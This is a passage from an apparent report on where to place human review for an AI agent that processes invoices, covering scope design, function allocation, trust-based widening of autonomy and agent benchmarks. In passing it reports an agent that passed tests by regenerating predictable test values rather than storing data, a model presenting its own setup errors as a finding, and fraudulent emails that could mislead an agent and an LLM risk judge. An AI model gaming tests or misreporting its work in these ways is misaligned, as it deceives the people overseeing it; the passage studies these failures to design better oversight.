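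*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) compares seven arrangements for a research agent, including one with three fixed gates, one with six selected decision points and one with approval at every stage. Its stopping points follow the phases of research, not estimates of failure and cost. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which the benefit of human takeover in customer service depended on the type of failure, the worker's effort and the timing. This supports distinguishing between error modes, though the workers took over whole conversations rather than approving individual steps.

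There is also some evidence that building an AI system around the structure of a professional task helps. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and Chimenton, 2026), 800 people prepared for a negotiation. Those who used a workflow based on how professionals prepare covered more of the necessary points than those who used an ordinary AI chat. But the AI only helped with analysis, so nobody had to decide where it should stop.

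The company could fairly easily run a direct test on invoices. It would give the same agent the same batch of invoices with planted errors, and give the clerks the same number of review hours, under two arrangements: a good list of action types tiered by risk, and the checkpoints from the task analysis. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, and the company should also measure the money lost. If one arrangement caught 40% of the errors and the other 60%, about 95 planted errors under each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company would need more if only a few clerks took part, because each clerk tends to miss the same kinds of error repeatedly.

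## Setting the limits of the agent's task and of the review

A checkpoint determines where the agent stops. The company also has to set the agent's scope, which is what it may do before the checkpoint, and the reviewer's scope, which is what the clerk must judge there. An agent whose scope is too loose may finish the risky part of an operation before anyone looks at it. If the reviewer's scope is vague, the clerk may carefully check the price of the brackets but not whose bank account the money is going to.

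### From an operation to a written scope

An operation in HTA contains most of the agent's scope. The goal carries over unchanged. The input becomes the trigger and the list of information the agent may rely on, the action becomes the list of permitted actions, and the feedback becomes the evidence of completion. The analyst must add the conditions that require the agent to hand the work over. Some of these come from stopping rules in the plan, and others from error modes that no later step would expose.

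In operation 4, the call-back changes who does the work. In the original tree the agent called the supplier. Now the agent finds the contact (4.1), the clerk gets the confirmation (4.2), and the agent updates the record (4.3). An illustrative scope for the agent might be:

| Part of the scope | Operation 4 |
|---|---|
| Goal | The account on file belongs to the supplier |
| Trigger | A program finds that the account number on an invoice differs from the one on file, and holds the supplier's payments |
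| Permitted inputs | The invoice, the supplier file and past payments. Phone numbers and instructions in the invoice or its covering email are not evidence |
| Permitted actions | Look up the phone number on file, send the clerk a request, and enter the new account number after the clerk confirms it |
| Forbidden actions | Contacting the supplier about the change, or editing the supplier's phone number or email address |
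| Evidence of completion | A record of the clerk's call, and an account number on file that matches the one the supplier gave |
| Hand over to the head of accounts if | The file has no phone number, somebody changed the number in the last 90 days, or the supplier has already changed banks this year |

The rules about phone numbers are needed because the call-back only works if the number on file is genuine. Without them, a fraudster could ask the company to update the phone number, wait a few weeks, and then send the new bank details.

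Software should enforce as much of the scope as possible, because an agent may not follow written instructions, as happened with the manager agent in Fournier and colleagues' calculator experiment. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* also warns against letting a language model decide how risky a request is if the model reads the same untrusted content as the agent. A fraudulent email could mislead both, so an ordinary program compares the account numbers in the table. No program can stop an instruction in an email from misleading the agent, but the agent can do much less damage if it has no permission to edit phone numbers.

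Open-ended work, such as reducing late deliveries, is harder to scope because the agent picks its own subgoals. In *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, Simões-Marques (2026) describes the user of such an agent as managing outcomes and constraints instead of steps. Simões-Marques proposes a "semantic checkpoint", where the agent presents the subgoals it has inferred and a person approves them before it acts. The agent would then draft part of its own scope, and a buyer could strike out "threaten to change supplier" before the agent contacts any supplier. The proposal is conceptual, though, and in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, people who could edit an agent's plan still accepted many wrong answers.

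### The scope of the review

The clerk's scope for the same operation is narrower than "approve or reject the change":

| Part of the scope | Review of operation 4 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Does somebody at the supplier's known number confirm the new account? Whether the invoice is due is a separate question |
| Evidence shown | The supplier's name, the phone number on file, and when and by whom it was last changed |
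| Evidence the clerk obtains | The account number, which the supplier reads out and the clerk types in |
| Options | Confirm the change, reject it and report a suspected fraud, or record that nobody could be reached |
| Time | Two working days, then a second clerk takes over. Payments stay on hold until somebody decides |

The request deliberately leaves out the new account number. If the clerk could see it, the easiest way to finish the task would be to copy it, or to read it to a busy bookkeeper who says yes. Instead, the clerk has to type the number the supplier gives over the phone, and a program can compare it with the new account number. A clerk who skips the call has nothing to enter without looking up the invoice, which takes more effort than pressing "approve".

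This goes against part of AWS's advice, which considers it a mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. That is good advice for a mismatch, where the clerk needs the history of short shipments to decide. But for a change of bank details, a persuasive account of why the change looks genuine could only weaken the one check that doesn't depend on the agent. The company can store the reasoning for later investigation and leave it off the clerk's screen.

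The time limit matters because a reviewer under pressure may approve just to clear the queue. Like IMDA, AWS recommends blocking the action if nobody responds. It also recommends a deadline and a backup reviewer. Blocking also delays payments to honest suppliers, so the company should tell them in advance that a change of bank details takes a few days.

### Dividing work by strengths

The two scopes split operation 4 between an agent and a clerk. Ergonomists call this kind of decision "function allocation", and they have argued about it since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed 11 statements about what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list in full.

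People seemed better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

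Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious than many of their readers. They wrote that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do", and noted that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also affect the decision. Their caution was justified, because computers overtook people at storing and retrieving records long ago, and language models can improvise. The agents that invented figures in Wang and colleagues' study, however, failed at copying data, which is repetitive work of the kind the list gives to machines.

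De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They argue that it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that people automate a function when a machine outperforms them at it. But they treat the list as a theory that explains designers' past decisions, not as a guide for making new ones. Their defence may well be right, but it would not help the invoice company decide who should call the supplier.

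Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. In operation 4, automation is high when a program compares account numbers and the agent finds the contact, low when the clerk decides, and high again when the agent enters the result. IMDA's levels of human involvement, by contrast, describe the whole arrangement.

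Parasuraman and colleagues rate the automation of decisions on a ten-level scale. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. The two may look almost identical on a clerk's screen, but at the sixth level the payment goes through even if the clerk is at lunch and never sees it. Operation 4 should never go above the fifth level. A veto period might suit a $90 mismatch with a familiar supplier.

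The levels describe what the computer is allowed to do, which can differ a lot from who is really in control. For example, a clerk who approves every request has formal authority over the payments but almost no influence on them.

### The problem of leftovers

The standard objection to dividing work by strengths is that the person gets whatever the machine can't do, which may not add up to a sensible job. In the selected reviews from the earlier comparison, for example, the clerk would spend about 23 hours per 1,000 invoices on mismatches and phone calls, and would never process the routine invoices from which the clerks learned what normal looks like.

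Dekker and Woods (2002) go further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* and reject "who does what" methods altogether (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automating one part of the work changes the rest. Instead of dividing up tasks, they would ask how people and machines can get along together. This is a strong criticism of the Fitts list, but their question doesn't settle who calls the supplier, and somebody still has to decide that.

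Other researchers keep function allocation but try to improve it. *Requirements for effective function allocation* adds the condition that each person or machine must be capable of its whole set of functions, not just each one separately, which a list of strengths omits. The set includes the teamwork that the allocation creates, such as writing and answering requests. A companion paper, *Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation*, proposes metrics for eight issues, including workload and the stability of the work environment, so that a designer can compare allocations before choosing one. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues that the people who commission, sponsor and use a system should join its designers in deciding the allocation.

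These replies are persuasive within their scope. They imply that a company should judge the clerk's 23 hours as a job, and sometimes give the clerk work that the agent could do more cheaply. Thirty routine invoices a month, at ten minutes each, would cost $150 in wages at $30 an hour. If this practice keeps the clerk's detection rate on mismatches from falling from 60% to 50%, it saves $600 for every 100 mismatches. Nobody has measured whether this much practice preserves the skill, so the company would be risking a small sum on an uncertain benefit.

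### Designing for joint work

Coactive design offers a more practical answer to Dekker and Woods. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed it in *Coactive Design* for teams of people and robots. They start from an ordinary HTA and add a column for the capacities (knowledge, skills, abilities and resources) that each part of the task requires. They then list the possible ways to share the work and, for each one, rate how well the main performer could do each part and how much the other party could help.

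The ratings are colours. For the performer, green means it can do the task, yellow means it can do the task but not fully reliably, orange means it has some ability but not enough, and red means it has none. For the supporter, green means its help would improve efficiency, yellow means its help would improve reliability, orange means the performer needs its help, and red means it cannot help. In the table below, the agent is the performer and the ratings are illustrative.

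| Part of operation 4 | Agent | Clerk's support | What the pair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Find a trusted contact | Yellow: may take the number from the invoice | Yellow: may know the bookkeeper | The clerk can see where the number came from and choose another contact |
| 4.2 Get confirmation | Orange: can place a call but may not notice an odd answer | Orange: has to make the call | The agent always asks before changing the record, and the clerk's answer binds it |
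| 4.3 Update the record | Green | Red: nothing to add | A program compares the two numbers |

The last column comes from three questions that Johnson and colleagues ask about every pairing: whether each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge (observability), rely on what the other will do (predictability), and influence the other's behaviour (directability). An approval button provides a little directability but often little of the other two. For example, a clerk who can stop a payment but can't see where the phone number came from can't judge well whether to stop it.

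Johnson and colleagues also distinguish between help that a task requires and help that improves how it is done but isn't required. A warehouse clerk who mentions that Friday's deliveries are late gives the second kind. A system built only around approvals has no way to receive this message, even though the message could prevent a morning of false mismatches.

The researchers used the method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US military research competition in which remote operators guided a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. At first they automated the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. This failed repeatedly, because the robot couldn't check its own grasp and the operator no longer had a chance to. Pausing after each step let the operator spot a bad grasp but not correct it, so every failure meant starting again. In the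 final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

Over five runs of the hose task, the team used about 50 of these scripts. Only half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight failures. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through one convenient display. The other 1% needed an older control for individual joints, without which the team would have failed three of the five runs. Similarly, if a company removes the clerks' old payment screen because they rarely use it, the clerks may be unable to complete a payment when the agent gets stuck.

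Johnson's team placed first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is decent evidence that the design worked but much weaker evidence for the method, since the winners may have been better engineers. The operator also watched one robot continuously for up to half an hour. An accounts clerk who gets a request every hour or so, between other jobs, will know far less about what the agent has been doing.

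The connection had a delay of at least half a second, so the operator couldn't help the robot balance, and the team worked on making the walking reliable. The same approach probably still applies to reading invoices. A clerk's review there costs more than it saves, so the company should spend the money on better reading and automatic comparison.

### Steps that stay human because people set the standard

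Everything so far assigns work according to who would do it better or catch more errors. As agents improve, they will get more of the work under this criterion. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) proposes a criterion that doesn't depend on ability. It calls a step a non-delegable juncture if people set the standard for doing it adequately and delegating the step would destroy that standard.

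Lehle and Kaesmayr start from the vigilance problem, which is worse because a system's own behaviour shapes how reliable people think it is. They conclude that oversight shouldn't rest only on a person's vigilance during the run, and that designers should also build human authority into the procedure at the steps where that authority is part of what the step means. A better agent doesn't change which steps these are, because they don't depend on whether an agent could produce a similar result.

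They apply this to qualitative content analysis, a research method for sorting material such as interview transcripts into categories, and find three such steps:

- **Curating domain knowledge.** Before any analysis, a specialist decides which concepts are relevant to the study. An agent could retrieve a list of concepts, but then nobody would have taken responsibility for the boundaries of the study.
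- **Refining the codebook.** The codebook defines the categories. An agent may propose categories or point out passages that don't fit, but a researcher accepts, changes or rejects each one, because a good category is one that somebody can defend in argument.
- **Communicative validation.** The researchers discuss the finished categories with the people they studied, or with peers. The agent can't stand in for them because it is not a member of the community whose agreement the researchers are seeking.

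Software then enforces all three. The agent can read the concepts and categories but can't change them, and it can't start sorting the material until somebody has recorded the validation. A second agent does the sorting and shares no memory with the agent that helped build the categories. The design doesn't rely on either agent's explanations, which may misrepresent how a model reached its output.

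Lehle and Kaesmayr acknowledge that they offer no empirical test, and that anyone looking for steps that can't be delegated in another field has to repeat the analysis there. A more basic problem is that their argument may be true by definition. If "a category" means something a researcher has defended, an agent can't produce one alone. But a research group that cared only about predicting which patients return to hospital could define its categories by how well they predict this, and could then delegate the step to an agent.

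The design doesn't fully solve the problem of vigilance either. A researcher who accepts, changes or rejects an agent's proposals is doing much the same job as a clerk handling approval requests. The researcher can also approve proposals without much thought, because the software guarantees only that a person signed.

For the invoice agent, the criterion gives different results from one based on error. Lehle and Kaesmayr would count calling the supplier about new bank details as delegable, because whether the account belongs to the supplier is a fact that no company decision can change. The clerk makes the call only because the agent is worse at it and a failure costs $40,000. If an automated service for confirming account ownership did better, the company should use it.

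By contrast, somebody has to decide how long the company will make an honest supplier wait to avoid one false invoice, or how large a loss it will accept in a bad month. An agent can work out the consequences of each choice, but it can't be wrong about the company's preference until the company has one. The costs in the p × c criterion include judgements like these, so an error-based analysis already depends on a few decisions that people have to make.

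This suggests using the two criteria for different decisions. Error rates and costs are the better guide to where the agent should stop on a particular invoice. Lehle and Kaesmayr's criterion is more useful for deciding who writes the rules, including the scopes. People make such decisions a few times a year and can prepare for them, so they are less likely to lose vigilance than on the four hundredth approval request of the month.

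### Widening and narrowing the scope

A scope that suits a new agent may be too narrow a year later. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) proposes changing the division of work as trust develops. Tying each expansion of scope to the agent's record is safer than relying on trust alone, because a clerk may come to trust an agent that has merely been lucky.

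The formula for the value of a review shows how good the record has to be. Leaving aside sound work that the clerk stops by mistake, a review is no longer worth its cost when p × c × d falls below r. For a mismatch, with an error cost of $600, a detection rate of 0.6 and a review cost of $5, this happens when

p < 5 / (600 × 0.6) ≈ 0.014

The company would need the agent to handle 216 mismatches without an error, by the rule that n clean runs put p below about 3/n. Since the clerks notice only 60% of the errors, it needs about 360 mismatches in which they find nothing wrong, which takes 3,600 invoices at 100 mismatches per 1,000. The agent currently gets one mismatch in ten wrong, so it will have to improve a great deal first.

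For changes of bank details, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.00056. Showing that the agent meets this limit would take 5,400 changes without an error, or 540,000 invoices, even if every error were detected. The company should keep the call-back unless it finds a better way to confirm accounts.

A company can also widen the scope for only some cases. For standing approvals like those in CodeBuddy, AWS suggests that each approval cover a specific command, resource or set of values, and that the company be able to audit and revoke it. High-risk actions should either be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. Under such a rule, the agent might be allowed until the end of June to settle short shipments worth up to $200 from 12 named suppliers by paying for what the warehouse recorded.

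The company could easily choose the wrong 12 suppliers. Even if the agent handles 20 mismatches from one supplier without error, its true error rate for that supplier could be as high as about 14%, and among 40 suppliers some will have a clean record by chance. The company should choose the group using criteria set in advance, such as low value and reliable delivery records, and then test the group as a whole.

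Once the clerks stop reviewing these cases, they stop producing evidence about them, so the company should keep checking a random sample. If the clerks find three or more wrong decisions in a sample of 50, the company should narrow the scope again, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if the true error rate were still 1.4%. For operation 4, one false account that gets through is enough reason to stop and investigate. It makes sense to narrow a scope faster than the company widened it, since a few weeks of unnecessary reviews cost much less than a few weeks of bad payments.

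Changing one scope can affect another. Johnson and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict how changing a machine's autonomy will affect the rest of the system. For example, if the clerks no longer see small mismatches, they may get worse at judging large ones.

### Why a new model or tool needs a fresh estimate

The 360 clean mismatches are evidence about one model with particular tools and instructions. The 3/n rule assumes that p stays the same, so the count starts again when the model changes. The new model may be better on average and still fail on invoices that the old one handled well.

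A new or updated tool can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. For example, a supplier database might return "not found" when a name doesn't match exactly, which leads the agent to hand the case over. After an update, the database returns the closest match instead. The agent now gets a phone number every time, sometimes for a different company, and no longer hands these cases over, with no warning that this handover condition has stopped working.

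The National Academies similarly warn that seemingly small software changes in military AI can have unexpected results. They recommend testing with users before each update, particularly when it changes what people see or how the system behaves. For the invoice company, this means repeating the test with planted errors whenever the approval screen changes, because the clerks may catch more or fewer errors.

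If the company has stored past mismatches along with the right decisions, it can get fresh estimates by running the new model on all of them before the model handles a live payment. A clerk then needs to look only at the cases the model gets wrong. The old checkpoints should come back until the company has the results. Stored cases cover only old layouts and old tricks, so the company should also review a larger share of live cases for the first few weeks.

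The world can change while the model and tools stay the same. The National Academies call this concept drift, meaning that the relationship between a system's inputs and the right outputs shifts over time. For example, the bracket supplier used to send missing items within a week. If a new owner stops doing so, an agent that pays in full because of that history will start to lose money, even though it is still following the rule that justified widening its scope.

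## What agent evaluations measure and what task analysis measures

A company that has just changed its model usually can't get a new estimate of p from published evaluation scores. Most agent evaluations measure how often an agent finishes a whole task, while the p × c criterion requires the probability that a single operation fails in that company's work. But evaluations do provide counts of agents' actual errors, which task analysis mostly lacks.

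### Success on whole tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and the most common score is the share of them that an agent completes. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, describes τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that change a database. With no human reviewer involved, a program then compares the database with the correct version. The agent succeeds only if the two match and it has given the customer the required information.

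OpenAI published figures of this kind for its own research in November 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the report behind these figures, calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier". A manager who placed checkpoints using only the 46% average would probably review the training-run checks too much and the coding too little.

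### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long people take to complete it. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to complete tasks at which the agent has a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent attempts each task six times, and programs score the results. METR then fits a curve, which in simplified form is

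chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β describes how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. People check runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring program, but nobody corrects the agent's work during a run.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In the original paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

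A 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean an agent can be trusted with an invoice that takes a clerk ten minutes. METR warns that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which is far too low for payments. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

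*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes. Most of the invoice agent's operations probably fall in or below that range, so the time a clerk takes is a poor predictor of how likely the agent is to fail.

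The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than the horizons' actual lengths. That is fine for forecasting, but a company deciding whether to review today's payments needs the actual lengths.

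### Partial credit and repeated runs

Some evaluators give partial credit for a task. Xu and colleagues describe two scores for GDP.pdf, a benchmark of professional work with documents: the average share of criteria an agent meets, and the share of tasks on which it meets all of them. A language model does the grading, and no reviewer takes part.

An average score can make an agent look more useful than it is. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye graded AI models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI (*We tried to automate Epoch*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

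In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could process) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An analyst would trace the bad conclusion to one error at the setup step. A grader who scores setup and write-up separately might still give the write-up most of its points.

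Some benchmarks weight criteria by importance. PRBench uses weights from −10 to 10, so harmful content lowers the score. These weights are the closest standard scoring comes to the c in p × c, but they reflect how important each criterion is to a good answer, not what a failure would cost a particular company.

Other evaluators run the same task several times. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, an agent will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time. Pass^k is closer to what a company needs, because if an agent makes eight payments, all eight must be correct. The grader is the same as for a single run, and again nobody reviews the work.

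Repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't independent. According to METR, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Those proportions may have changed since GPT-5, a 2025 model, but the distinction between random and consistent failures matters for checkpoints. Suppose the invoice agent misreads 2% of totals. If these errors occur at random, the company can have the agent read every invoice twice and send any disagreement to a clerk, and both readings will be wrong only 0.04% of the time. If the agent always misreads the same layouts, a second reading won't help, and the company should identify those layouts and send invoices that use them to a clerk.

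### Experts who grade real work

Programs can grade only work with a checkable answer. METR says that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The latest results of this kind come from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI in November, with people grading the results by hand. None of the models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. So two agents with similar published scores may still differ greatly in how well they do a company's own work.

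The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a good reason not to let an agent decide alone whether its work needs review.

The graders at Epoch AI saw only finished work and didn't intervene while the models were doing it. Their scores measure how much was wrong when the model stopped, but not whether a colleague reading the work quickly would have noticed the errors. Grading is much easier than reviewing because a grader has a list of criteria and is looking for faults.

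### Shared testing software

A score also depends on the harness that connects the model to its tools. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore treats the model, the harness, the environment and whoever delegates the task as a single system. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) uses common testing and scoring software to compare models and harnesses across several benchmarks. It involves no human reviewer either.

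HAL also records what each agent costs to run, so users can find the agents for which no alternative is both cheaper and more accurate. This cost is the price of the model calls, whereas c is the damage from a failure. An agent that costs two cents less per invoice saves $200 over 10,000 invoices, but a single extra payment to a fraudster could lose more than that.

HarnessTax, a study cited by Xu and colleagues, found that the same model had similar success rates under different harnesses but very different running costs. Other work found that the harness also affects success. The invoice company therefore can't take p from a leaderboard, even if its model ranks first, because the leaderboard's tests didn't use the company's supplier database and instructions.

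### The two approaches compared

The table compares typical practice, though some evaluators and analysts do better.

| Question | Agent evaluation | Task analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A whole task, done by one model in one harness | One operation and its goal, whoever does it |
| Source of probabilities | Counts of successes and failures | Analysts' estimates, unless somebody tests the operation |
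| Treatment of cost | Usually the price of running the agent | The damage a failure does |
| Treatment of the reviewer | Usually absent | An operation with its own errors |
| Agreement between analysts | High for programs, lower for people and language models | Often weak to moderate |
| Labour | One to two weeks per model at METR, once the tasks exist | Interviews and analysis for every workflow |
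| How fast results go out of date | With the next model or harness | Goals and costs when the work changes, p with the next model |

Graders can agree on a wrong verdict, and a scoring program can return the same wrong verdict every time. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was asked to speed up a program that stores and retrieves values. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every test, but it stored nothing and instead regenerated the test values, which were predictable. The paper also cites audits that found leading benchmarks had accepted some solutions because of vague task descriptions or faulty grading software.

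Evaluations also need human labour and judgement, even when scoring is automatic. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but they take longer because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people check for cheating. METR also had to time people on the tasks beforehand, and it used experts' estimates where it had no reliable times. So evaluations rely partly on estimates, though far less than task analyses do.

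### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose the company tests two agents on the same 1,000 invoices, 100 of which have a mismatch. Each agent handles 970 correctly. Agent A's 30 failures are all in operation 6, where it fails to notify the supplier. Agent B's are all in operation 3, where it makes the wrong decision about a mismatch. These figures are illustrative, and the review cost of $5 and detection rate of 60% are the same as before.

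| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on whole invoices | 97% | 97% |
| Cost of each failure | $5 | $600 |
| Total loss without review | $150 | $18,000 |
| Net result of reviewing all 100 mismatches | −$500 | +$10,300 |

With agent B, the company should review every mismatch. With agent A, the same checkpoint would cost $500 and catch nothing. Reviewing A's 1,000 notifications would cost $5,000 and prevent at most $150 of losses. A score that gave equal credit for each correct operation would barely distinguish the two agents, because each fails at one operation on 30 invoices.

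The test contains the information the company needs if someone reports the results by operation. Agent B is right on only 70% of mismatches, which is obvious once mismatches have their own row in the results. An evaluator can report results this way without using ergonomics, but has to know where each operation begins and ends and how serious a failure in each one would be.

The call-back should stay for both agents, because the test doesn't show whether either can safely work without it. If ten of the invoices had new bank details and both agents handled all ten correctly, each agent's true failure rate on such invoices could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

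### The case against task analysis

Agents may be changing too fast for task analysis. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the 27 hours it reported in November isn't far above the original forecast, though it comes from different tasks. Still, an analyst who spends two months on interviews and error tables could easily finish after the company has replaced the model.

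The analyst's estimates may also have been poor from the start, as they were for one common error in the aviation study. Faster methods don't solve this. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, to write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks. Forty-five workers judged 450 scenarios from their own jobs and rated their plausibility at 4.03 out of 5 on average. A second language model rated the whole set at 4.81. The method produced a lot of analysis for very little labour, but neither rating shows whether a plausible failure is common or never happens.

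A critic could therefore argue that the company should skip the tree and instead run each new model on last year's invoices, see which payments are wrong, and put checkpoints where the failures occur.

Placing checkpoints where the failures are is good advice for common errors. An analyst's guess that the agent misreads 2% of invoices adds very little once the company has counted the misreadings in 5,000 real ones. The advice works less well for frauds that nobody has tried yet, or for a changed bank account that turns up on one invoice in a hundred. The stored invoices also don't show what the clerks knew when they made their decisions. And somebody still has to trace each wrong payment to an operation before placing a checkpoint, which requires much of the task tree.

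### What needs measuring again

Defenders of task analysis can reply that goals and costs change much more slowly than p. Whichever model the company uses, the account on file must belong to the supplier, and a $40,000 payment to a criminal is a $40,000 loss. When a new model arrives, the company can keep the tree and the costs, measure only p again, and then update the table in a minute. If the failure rate on mismatches falls from 10% to 5%, the expected loss on an average invoice falls from $6 to $3.

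For the invoice agent, a better model mainly changes p, but it can also change the detection rate, d, because reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose a better model gets only 2% of mismatches wrong. At the old detection rate of 60%, each review is worth $600 × 0.02 × 0.6 − $5, or $2.20. If the clerks now catch only 40% of the errors, each review loses 20 cents. A company that measured p again but not d would keep paying for a checkpoint that loses money.

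A new model may also fail in ways that aren't on the old list of error modes. The analyst should read a sample of its failures before relying on that list, since a test for misread totals won't reveal that the agent has started paying credit notes.

Some changes take too long to appear in either kind of test. The erosion of people's skills and their ability to oversee the agent was the second-largest category in La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios, at 21.3%. This is a share of imagined scenarios, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is. But an evaluation that runs the agent alone can't detect this erosion, and neither can a one-day test with experienced clerks.

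The reply is weaker for open-ended work. If a new model can negotiate with suppliers instead of just reminding them about late deliveries, the company will probably give it different goals, and both the old tree and the old p will be out of date.

### Building tests from the tree

The two approaches work well together if the company uses the tree to design its tests. Krentsel and colleagues describe two kinds of gap that a test can miss. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and what the written requirements say. A model gap is a difference between test conditions and real-world conditions, where "model" means a model of the environment, not a language model. Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements under the test conditions closes neither gap.

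Task analysis can narrow both gaps. The original table of operations left out the search for an earlier payment of the same invoice. This was a requirement gap, and a test written from that table would have passed an agent that paid twice. If developers build test data in which every delivery is entered on the day it arrived, they leave a model gap, which the clerks could point out by mentioning Friday deliveries.

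Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in a changing world, partly because people often discover what they want only when they see the results. In one of their examples, nobody realises that a person should approve large refunds until an agent has paid a four-figure one. The company will therefore have to keep adding test cases after the agent goes live.

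For each operation, the company could write some ordinary test cases, some that trigger its rare branches, and at least one for every credible error mode. For operation 2, these might include a routine order, an order that arrives in two deliveries, and two suppliers with nearly identical names. Because every operation has a success state, a program can record the first operation that fails to reach it.

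The company can also insert errors on purpose. It might start the agent after operation 1 with a wrong total already on record, and see whether the agent discovers the error while matching. Suppose it does this 200 times, with software that blocks the final payments. The results, which are invented, might be:

- The agent finds and corrects 120 of the errors itself.
- The other 80 reach a clerk, who notices 32.
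- The clerk corrects 28 of those 32 properly and enters another wrong amount for the other four.
- The remaining 52 errors, or 26% of the original 200, would have led to wrong payments.

This gives the company separate figures for recovery by the agent (60%), detection by the clerk (40%) and the quality of the clerk's interventions (28 out of 32). If recovery is poor, the company might add an automatic comparison of totals. If detection is poor, it might improve the approval request, and if corrections are poor, it might make the original invoice easier to access.

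The clerk's 40% applies only to errors the agent has missed. If the company planted all 200 errors directly into approval requests, the clerk would also see the 120 that the agent normally finds. Those are probably easier to catch, so the detection rate would look too high. Invented errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones, so copies of mistakes from the agent's own failed runs would be better where the company has them.

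### Scoring the agent and reviewer together

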